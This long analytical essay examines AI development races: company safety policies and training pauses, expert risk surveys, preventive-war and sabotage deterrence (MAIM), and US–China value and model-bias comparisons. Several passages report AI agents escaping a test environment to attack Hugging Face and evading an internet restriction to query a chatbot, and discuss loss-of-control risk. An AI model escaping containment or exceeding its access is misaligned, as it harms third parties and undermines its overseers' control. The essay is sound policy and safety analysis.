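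The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals that the company will grade itself against. It also adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

Competition was part of Anthropic's reasoning for narrowing its safety pledge. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

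This looks a lot like the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic kept its promise while the required safeguards were, by its own account, manageable, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which they might not be. But the ambiguity of the tests would be a problem even for a company with no competitors. The original policy also had some of the influence Anthropic hoped for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish theirs.

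### Two pauses under competition

A few months later, OpenAI paused some of its training, which was roughly what Anthropic had stopped promising to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays".

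Its main competitor, Anthropic, didn't do the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

The first pause didn't solve the problem. On September 20 another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. The company then stopped training its most advanced models again while it fixed the gap and tested the repair (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). This pause lasted until October 1.

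So a leading company can stop for a while, despite real losses, without any promise that others will do the same. That counts against the strongest version of the race argument, that restraint by one company is pointless or impossible. It doesn't show that a company would stop for long, or over a danger that had not yet caused harm. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and both followed embarrassing incidents that OpenAI was responsible for. An escaped agent hurts its own developer first, through investigations, lost customers and possible lawsuits, unlike the disaster in the 2013 model. A selfish company therefore has good reason to prevent another escape, but much less reason to spend months preventing a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

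Anthropic's conduct later in the year is a slightly better test. It delayed the main training of a new frontier model by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. But six weeks is short compared with the time safety research might need.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of opinion on these pressures. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

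For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics" had an average severity of 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and once on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks:

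| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Catastrophe" here includes any harm worse than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12.0% to 21.6%.

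The last column, calculated from the study's figures, suggests that the experts think competition is easier to deal with than the other dangers. But the comparison is a little circular, because the second scenario assumes that companies and governments are already making an effort, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not. The term "pragmatic efforts" is also deliberately vague in the study, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

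The high ranking may overstate the risk, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who study races may worry about them more than most. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone on the panel for their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common answers. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The ratings are better evidence that informed people take the problem seriously than of how large it is.

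The study also can't distinguish foreign from domestic competition, because its definition covers races between "AI developers or state-like actors".

### Foreign rivals and competitors at home

The companies' own conduct suggests that most of the day-to-day pressure on American developers comes from one another. Anthropic's announcement of its new policy refers to other developers and to a government that has put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, but it doesn't mention China. A Chinese laboratory several months behind OpenAI could not have overtaken it during its 25 days of pauses, but Anthropic or Google could easily have gained ground on it.

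Foreign rivalry matters more in Washington, where fear of China is the most common argument against a law that would bind every American company equally. That fear helps keep the domestic race going even when no engineer or executive is thinking about China. Companies and politicians also oppose regulation to protect profits and growth, and would do so without a foreign rival. Nobody has measured how much each motive contributes to the opposition.

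The companies now say they want help to slow down. At the end of November 2026, Amodei called for legislation to slow frontier AI. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards so that careful companies wouldn't lose out to careless ones. 凤凰网 notes that they didn't mention a role for government in their proposal. Companies would find it hard to coordinate a slowdown by themselves, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* points out.

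OpenAI still treats rivalry between countries as a reason to build. The post containing its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, describes commercial competition as a source of progress and says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. If a government took over frontier development, as some Americans have proposed, competition at home would largely disappear, and the main remaining reason to hurry would be fear of the foreign rival. The bomb project and the missile build-up would then be much closer precedents than they are today.

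## How a race could lead to sabotage or war

A state that fears a rival's AI can speed up its own AI work, and it can also try to stop the rival by sabotage or force. It may launch a preventive attack, which means attacking now because it expects the rival to be much stronger later. Such an attack can seem like the better choice even to a government that would much rather have peace.

War is puzzling because it destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives them roughly what they would have got by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained one reason they might fail to reach one, which is that a rising state can't bind itself not to use the strength it will gain later. In 2006 Robert Powell, another political scientist, traced several other routes to war back to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

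### When attacking beats waiting

Suppose two states disagree over something worth 1 now and 2 later, such as influence over a region that AI will make richer. The declining state would win a war with a probability of 0.6 now but only 0.2 later, because its rival's AI is improving faster. Whoever wins keeps the prize in both periods, and fighting costs each side 0.1. (All the numbers are invented.)

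If the declining state attacks now, it gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 on average. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize now, which is worth 1. Later, the declining state would probably lose a war. Fighting then would get it only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 on average, so the rising state has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the declining state attacks.

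Neither government in this example is aggressive or badly informed, and both would prefer a bargain that gave the declining state 1 now and 0.8 later. The declining state would then have 1.8 instead of 1.7, and the rising state would have 1.2 instead of the 1.1 it can expect from war. The rising state would gladly promise this today, but the declining state knows that the rising state could cut the 0.8 to 0.3 once it was stronger.

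Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement, in which a winning United States promises not to interfere with China, has the same weakness. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might offer a way out by helping states make binding commitments. This would avert a preventive war only if such commitments became possible before the shift in power that the weaker state fears.

### What nuclear weapons change

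Now suppose that war costs each side 1 instead of 0.1:

| Declining state's choice | War costs 0.1 | War costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Keep the peace (at most) | 1.3 | 1 |

With the higher cost, the declining state would lose more from a later war than it could hope to win, so its threat to fight is not credible and the rising state can keep everything in the second period. Even so, the declining state prefers peace if it gets more than 0.8 of the prize now. With these numbers, attacking stops making sense once the cost of war exceeds 0.8. The losses from a real nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost anything two governments could be fighting over.

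Nuclear weapons also make the shift in power itself smaller. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome. If this gives the declining state a 0.5 chance of getting its way later, instead of 0.2, peace is worth up to 1.9 to it even if war costs only 0.1, so it has no reason to attack.

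This protection depends on what leaders believe about AI. If they expect a rival's AI to cancel their nuclear deterrent, the later chance falls back to 0.2 or lower. If they also think the later prize is a decisive strategic advantage, worth 10 instead of 2, they would accept a war costing up to 5.6. Fearon thinks such fears are mistaken, but the strategist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. He therefore advises a country that is ahead not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. Washington would find this hard, because much of the promotion of AGI comes from companies that want investment.

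Nuclear weapons also deter invasion better than they deter sabotage. Suppose sabotage itself lowers a state's payoff by only 0.1 but might set off a nuclear war that lowers it by 10. If sabotage otherwise worked as well as the attack in the first example, it would be worth 1.7 minus ten times the chance of nuclear war. Peace would be worth 1.3, so a declining state would still gain from sabotage if that chance was below 4%.

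### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this temptation could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They claim that any state that tries to gain dominance through superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and that if every state knows this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

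The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that MAIM works by stopping a dangerous project before it can succeed, whereas MAD works by threatening retaliation after an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

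MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. The forecast, as Oscar Delaney describes it in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, is that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will stop it by force. The advice, meant to make this less dangerous, is that states should tell each other what would provoke them, escalate one step at a time, avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like an escalation, and open those projects to inspection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note one attraction of mutual deterrence, that it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up, as a race does.

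**Red lines.** In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state will act. Its rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it. American deterrence over Taiwan roughly meets these conditions, because China could not launch a large invasion unnoticed.

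Such a line is much harder to draw in AI research. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But a state can approach that point in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. A model built for ordinary programming will also be better at AI research, and developers can improve it after training in ways they did not foresee. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may not be a distinct or observable event. Abecassis adds that fully automated research might produce superintelligence before a rival could respond.

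Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have that last stage taking months to years. They also argue that vague red lines can work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but everyone can see a national blackout. Uncertainty about how large an attack would provoke a response is easier to manage than uncertainty about whether a rival has done anything at all.

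**Visibility.** Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten punishment. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence project would need so much computing power that its energy use would reveal it. Such a project seems less likely to stand out now that companies build enormous data centers to serve ordinary customers. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that observers can distinguish authorized from unauthorized uses of computing power by outside signs alone.

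Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them, because developers can restart from an earlier version. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. A delay may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world. To deter that government, a rival would have to threaten things the government values besides AI, which would make escalation much more likely.

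The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in March 2025. A state that stops its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project. Suppose a finished project is worth 10 and has a 30% chance of surviving sabotage. Continuing is then worth 3 on average, minus what the state spends on the work and whatever else it loses in the attacks, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if that spending and those other losses total more than 3.

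Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. It could make the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, less attractive and force an aggressive state to spend money on protection. If that state carried on anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These claims are plausible but much weaker than the word "assured" suggests.

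*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, objects that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply here, which is that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. That is true, but their escalation ladder is also meant to warn rivals, and a state can't interpret a warning if it doesn't know who sent it. It may also retaliate against the wrong country.

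Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets now, because data centers are too large and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security. But companies have good reasons to improve their security, since poor security also lets spies and criminals steal their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

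The United States and China are also not equally vulnerable to attack. Mueller points out that the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. China has less computing power, so losing one large site would probably hurt it more. A threat that falls mainly on one side is a poor basis for mutual restraint. Washington could not easily reassure China by making the American industry more vulnerable, because private companies own most of it.

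Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and fear that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the aggressor is the state trying to dominate everyone else. They add that a race to superintelligence would create the risk of early attacks whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. A frightened government indeed doesn't need a published doctrine to attack, but a doctrine that makes sabotage a normal response could still lead governments to use it sooner, and against projects whose purpose they have misread.

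Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Those activities are easier to see and stop. But this would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied this question in a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they doubt that the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Mueller cites it when discussing a different danger, that a state that already has AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. Even a leading state is declining, in the sense used in the earlier example, if it expects its rival to catch up.

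There are other reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States develop superintelligence first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, espionage would make more sense than sabotage. Mueller also notes that major wars have been rare in the past 80 years, even though states have always had enemies.

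But governments have risked nuclear war before to prevent a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

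Leaders might also convince themselves that a small attack would not escalate. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which Chinese planners face permanent subordination and hope that a limited strike on American AI facilities would not provoke full nuclear retaliation. Countries with weak AI programs may be even more desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

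A deliberate great-power war over AI seems unlikely as long as superintelligence remains a forecast. Covert sabotage is much more likely because it is cheap and deniable. Mueller thinks limited attacks are the hardest to deter, and a war over AI would probably start with one.

Mueller divides the ways to prevent such attacks into protecting oneself, threatening retaliation, and making peace more attractive to the rival. These approaches can conflict. Weapons that make retaliation credible also make the rival feel less safe, and a country can't both protect its data centers fully and leave them exposed to reassure others. Some measures, such as spreading facilities out and getting better at identifying attackers, make an attack less tempting without giving the rival much new to fear.

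### Taiwan

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if neither starts a war over AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island as its own, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to lead to war.

American companies owe much of their advantage in computing power to chips made in Taiwan, while US export controls keep many of the best chips out of China. A war that stopped production there would therefore damage American AI more than Chinese AI, at least at first. A Chinese government that feared a permanent American lead might count that as a benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

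This is still a weak reason to invade. Data centers would keep running on their existing chips, so the United States would lose growth in computing power before it lost its lead. A war would also do enormous damage to China's own economy. AI is more likely to matter by changing how each side sees an existing crisis. If officials in Beijing think that waiting favors the United States, they have less reason to leave Taiwan's status unsettled. Officials in Washington who know this may mistake ordinary military exercises for preparations for an attack.

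A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI facilities elsewhere. Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry during such a war to weaken its economy or pressure its leaders, even if AI had nothing to do with the original dispute.

### Mistakes in a crisis

States can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose two states are in dispute over a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. If both think the first state would win with a probability of 0.6, the first will accept any share above 0.5 and the second any share above 0.3, so a range of deals would satisfy both. But if each thinks it would win with a probability of 0.7, each wants at least 0.6, and no division can satisfy both.

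AI makes this kind of disagreement more likely because it is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already penetrated its computers. But Fearon argues that commanders who suspect an enemy is inside their systems have more reason not to start a complicated operation, because they can't be confident it will work. This would help only if both sides had similar doubts.

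The damage from a nuclear war also leaves more room for a deal. If each side loses 1 by fighting, even two very optimistic governments can find a division that both prefer to war. Misjudging strength is therefore most dangerous in conflicts that both sides expect to keep small, such as a blockade or a series of cyberattacks.

Faster weapons could make those conflicts harder to contain. Brundage warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems respond to each other and do serious harm before people can step in. OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company without anyone telling them to. If similar agents broke into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing might well mistake it for American sabotage.

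The worst mistakes would involve nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this rule. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that was falling behind and feared losing its weapons or leaders to a sudden strike would have the strongest reason to automate.

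AI might make better decisions than frightened and exhausted people, but it also learns biases from human data, and adversaries can manipulate it. The strategist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, suggests that an AI programmed to treat opponents as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Even sensible precautions could make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Fearon thinks a state could stop an enemy's AI from hijacking its missiles by programming them in advance, so that they need no contact after launch. This could restore the state's deterrent, but it would also leave the state unable to call back missiles it had launched.

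### Whether faster development would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues that speed would shorten the uncertain period before AGI, and she draws on the early Cold War to make her case. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks full AGI may be 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertainty could also last a long time. Once AGI exists, it could help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. States could build their own systems and still agree on common ways to test them, so that their forecasts would begin to converge.

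Better forecasts might prevent wars that start because both sides expect to win, but they would not prevent the war in the first example, where both states know the odds exactly and the declining state attacks because it knows it is declining. A better forecast could make war more likely by convincing a government that its position was about to collapse.

A faster shift in power makes that problem harder. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.6 to 0.5 between the two periods, peace would be the better choice even if war reduced its payoff by just 0.1. A slow change gives the two states time to adjust their bargain and strengthen their defences, while a sudden one may leave the weaker state with a single chance to act. Brundage similarly argues that Cold War governments had years to work out how to live with nuclear weapons, but that AI could change the balance of power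 within weeks or months.

Kreps's argument also depends on openness, since governments would need to see one another's test results and have some idea of how much computing power each was using. Openness looks more useful than the speed in the proposal, and states could adopt it without hurrying.

Rendall and colleagues count war among three risks of an AI race, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. States in earlier arms races also risked defeat and war, but they did not have to worry that their weapons would pursue goals of their own. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. A government that fears defeat may cut its safety work, and Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might even accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

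Governments' beliefs about superintelligence can also lower one risk while raising another. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against an AI that escapes their control. If warnings about loss of control convince them that superintelligence is possible, they may take more care with their own systems but also have more reason to attack someone else's.

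## Whose values the winner would carry into the future

A government that accepts a higher chance of losing control in order to beat a rival must think the rival's success would be very bad. A short calculation shows how bad it would have to be.

Let a state's own success be worth 1, its rival's success 1 − *e*, and a disaster 0, where *e* is the state's enmity. Suppose that racing carries a 25% chance of disaster, and that if there is no disaster, a state that races comes first 70% of the time. Holding back lowers these figures to 10% and 50%. (All the numbers are invented.)

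- Racing is worth 0.75 × (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *e*)), or 0.75 − 0.225*e*.
- Holding back is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *e*)), or 0.9 − 0.45*e*.

Racing is better only if *e* is above two thirds. An American official who thinks a Chinese-led future would be half as good as an American-led one should therefore hold back, while one who thinks it would be a quarter as good should race. The threshold moves a long way if only the danger of racing changes:

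| Chance of disaster if the state races | Racing is better if *e* is above |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.83 |
| 35% | 0.98 |

Once the chance of disaster passes about 36%, racing is worse even for a state that finds its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Racing is also harder to justify if it adds little to the chance of winning. If it raised that chance only from 50% to 60%, a state facing a 25% risk of disaster would have to find its rival's success as bad as a disaster for racing to break even. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) accepts that the free world should get the technology first, and that this matters more as AI becomes more powerful. But it argues that safety measures would barely change who wins. If so, even strong enmity is a poor reason to skip them.

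The rivalry considered here is over what each country would do with AI it successfully controlled. The risk that a rival would lose control of its AI is a separate concern, to be counted among the possible disasters. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* takes up that risk first, asking which country's laboratories seem likely to produce an aligned system at all. A contributor to the online discussion *Why is it worse for x-risk for China to win the AI race?* thinks the harm of a Chinese victory is split fairly evenly between a greater risk of AI takeover and a worse future if there is no takeover. Sharing safety research with Chinese laboratories would reduce the risk of takeover but would not improve the future China would create without one.

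Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, calls the second half the "beneficial US hegemony thesis". This is the claim that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country with a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz observes that people who favour racing usually assume this without arguing for it.

### The case that a Chinese-led future would be much worse

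Some of the harshest criticism of China's government comes from inside the country. In February 2020 the legal scholar Xu Zhangrun, then at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published an essay on the coronavirus that called the system "big data totalitarianism". Xu argued that a government that silences people who raise the alarm can't learn of its mistakes in time. Police detained Xu that July, and the university dismissed him. A government with superintelligence could watch everyone at almost no cost.

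*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* (2025) makes a more philosophical case for an American lead. It concedes that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might relax its controls on speech if nobody could overthrow it, because it would have less to fear from dissent, though it notes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely done so. It also predicts that AI would help a centrally planned economy avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward and, tentatively, that the average person would live fairly well.

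The author thinks such a future would lose moral progress. Over recent centuries many societies came to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, often because a few people were free to argue for ideas that most others found absurd. If the best possible future depends on many more such discoveries, a comfortable world run according to Xi Jinping Thought could miss most of what was possible. The author doesn't blame Chinese culture for this, and points to Taiwan, which shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

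On this argument, enmity depends heavily on how one measures a future. Suppose people in a Chinese-led future had lives 80% as good as in an American-led one. Someone who counts only how well those people live would put *e* at 0.2. Someone who thinks most of the value lies in what an open society might still discover could put *e* at 0.9 for the same future. But anyone who uses the second measure has to apply it to the United States too. If an American-led future would achieve 2% of what is possible and a Chinese-led one 1%, *e* is only 0.5, which is below the threshold in the first example.

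### The case that the difference would be smaller

Chinese and American people want many of the same things from AI, such as cures for diseases and less drudgery, and either country's government would probably provide some of them. In a 2020 paper, researchers in Britain and China, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that people underestimate how much of the distrust between the two cultures on AI ethics comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government said that AI should serve the well-being of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines around it. Any government would say the same, and the initiative doesn't specify who would stop a state from abusing the technology.

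States also change. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. China changed greatly between Mao Zedong's rule and Deng Xiaoping's. If such change remained possible, a bad government with superintelligence might last a century rather than forever, and *e* would be much smaller. But Deng's reforms began only after Mao died, and Taiwan's rulers gave way partly because they needed the consent of their own people and of the United States. Advanced AI could remove the need for either's consent, and it might even extend rulers' lives. Hopes for gradual change are therefore weakest in the case that worries supporters of a race.

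Democracies aren't permanent either. A contributor to the forum discussion *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to …* points out that a system with a 99% chance of surviving each period is more than 99% likely to fail within 459 periods, which is less than five centuries if each period is a year. Locking in the US Constitution would also lock in its weaknesses. The calculation assumes that the risk never falls, though a stable society might manage to reduce it. It is still a fair objection to comparing an eternal dictatorship with an equally eternal democracy.

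The fullest argument for a small *e* is *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* (2026). Its author held the usual view until hearing a podcast interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The author reasons that a party preoccupied with staying in power has a selfish motive to stop an AI that could rival it. The essay also cites Chinese court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which suggest the government is willing to put other goals ahead of speed. The author is less sure that the party's monitors would work. People in authoritarian systems who report problems often suffer for it, so a worried engineer in China would have to warn the party privately and hope that someone listened.

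Most of this concerns the chance of losing control, not how good a Chinese success would be. On values, the essay relies mainly on doubts about the United States. The author expects American AI to entrench an oligarchy because the country already shares its wealth so unequally, and cites a Gallup poll in which more people around the world disapproved than approved of each country's leadership. In the discussion below the essay, the author admits to being "a little hand-wavey" about how China would use AI for repression. This is a large omission because repression is the main reason given for a high *e*. Even so, the author would narrowly prefer an American victory.

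The comparison with loss of control is the best reason to keep *e* well below 1. In any future that people still run, someone can change course, even if only a few have the power to do it, whereas nobody could if AI killed everyone or permanently took all power away from people. A person who would rather live under the Chinese government than die has an *e* below 1 for their own case. A regime that used its power for cruelty on a vast scale could be worse than extinction, but neither essay expects that of China.

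Reasonable values of *e* seem to range from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending mostly on how permanent one expects the winner's rule to be. Most of that range favours holding back if racing carries a 25% risk, but favours racing if the risk is 15%. People who agree about China may therefore disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

Officials in Beijing can do the same calculation about an American victory. They would think of sanctions, regime change and an American plan for "global dominance", and might reach an equally high number.

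### What governments already require of AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The twelve official values include democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism, and few governments would object to most of them. The prohibitions in the same article matter more. They ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

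The internet regulator also checks compliance after launch. It reported that during a campaign from April to July 2025, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content.

The United States has no comparable rule for the public, but it sets political conditions on what the government buys. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which models must not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet that requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions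 it gives the model. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the company must pay to remove the system.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to add such terms to their purchasing rules. The memo lapses after two years unless the office decides otherwise. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked the government's purchasing agency to remove the requirements from its draft contract terms, calling the principles ill-defined. They could do this publicly without fear of arrest, which is one difference between the two systems.

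China's rule is much more restrictive than the American order because it limits what ordinary people can learn from AI, while the American order does not apply to private customers. But both governments have claimed some authority over which political views are acceptable in a model, and a company that depends on US federal contracts may not want to maintain a separate version of its model for other customers.

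China's measures exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public on the mainland, and the American order allows exceptions for national security systems. A secret state project to build superintelligence could be exempt in both countries, so these rules are weak evidence of what values either government would put into its most powerful AI.

### What studies find in the models

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested whether models already reflect the politics of the countries that make them. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Western models were more positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. When the researchers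 compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders.

Pan and Xu found a large difference between Chinese models and others on questions Beijing considers sensitive. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five less than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that it comes from censorship rather than weaker technology.

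On other subjects, the difference between Chinese and American models nearly disappears. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers in Hong Kong, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. One covered moral values such as loyalty and fairness, and the other asked whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second survey, the Chinese models leaned slightly less toward American answers than the American models did, but the difference was about a tenth the size of the overall lean. Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, changed little.

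*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) directly tested the claim of Buyl and colleagues. The study gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire that Swiss politicians answer before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models clustered left of the parliament's centre, and their country of origin didn't predict where they stood (*p* = 0.872, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 87% of the time). But when nine leading models had to vote on real Swiss referendums, the eight that gave usable answers mostly agreed with centrist parties.

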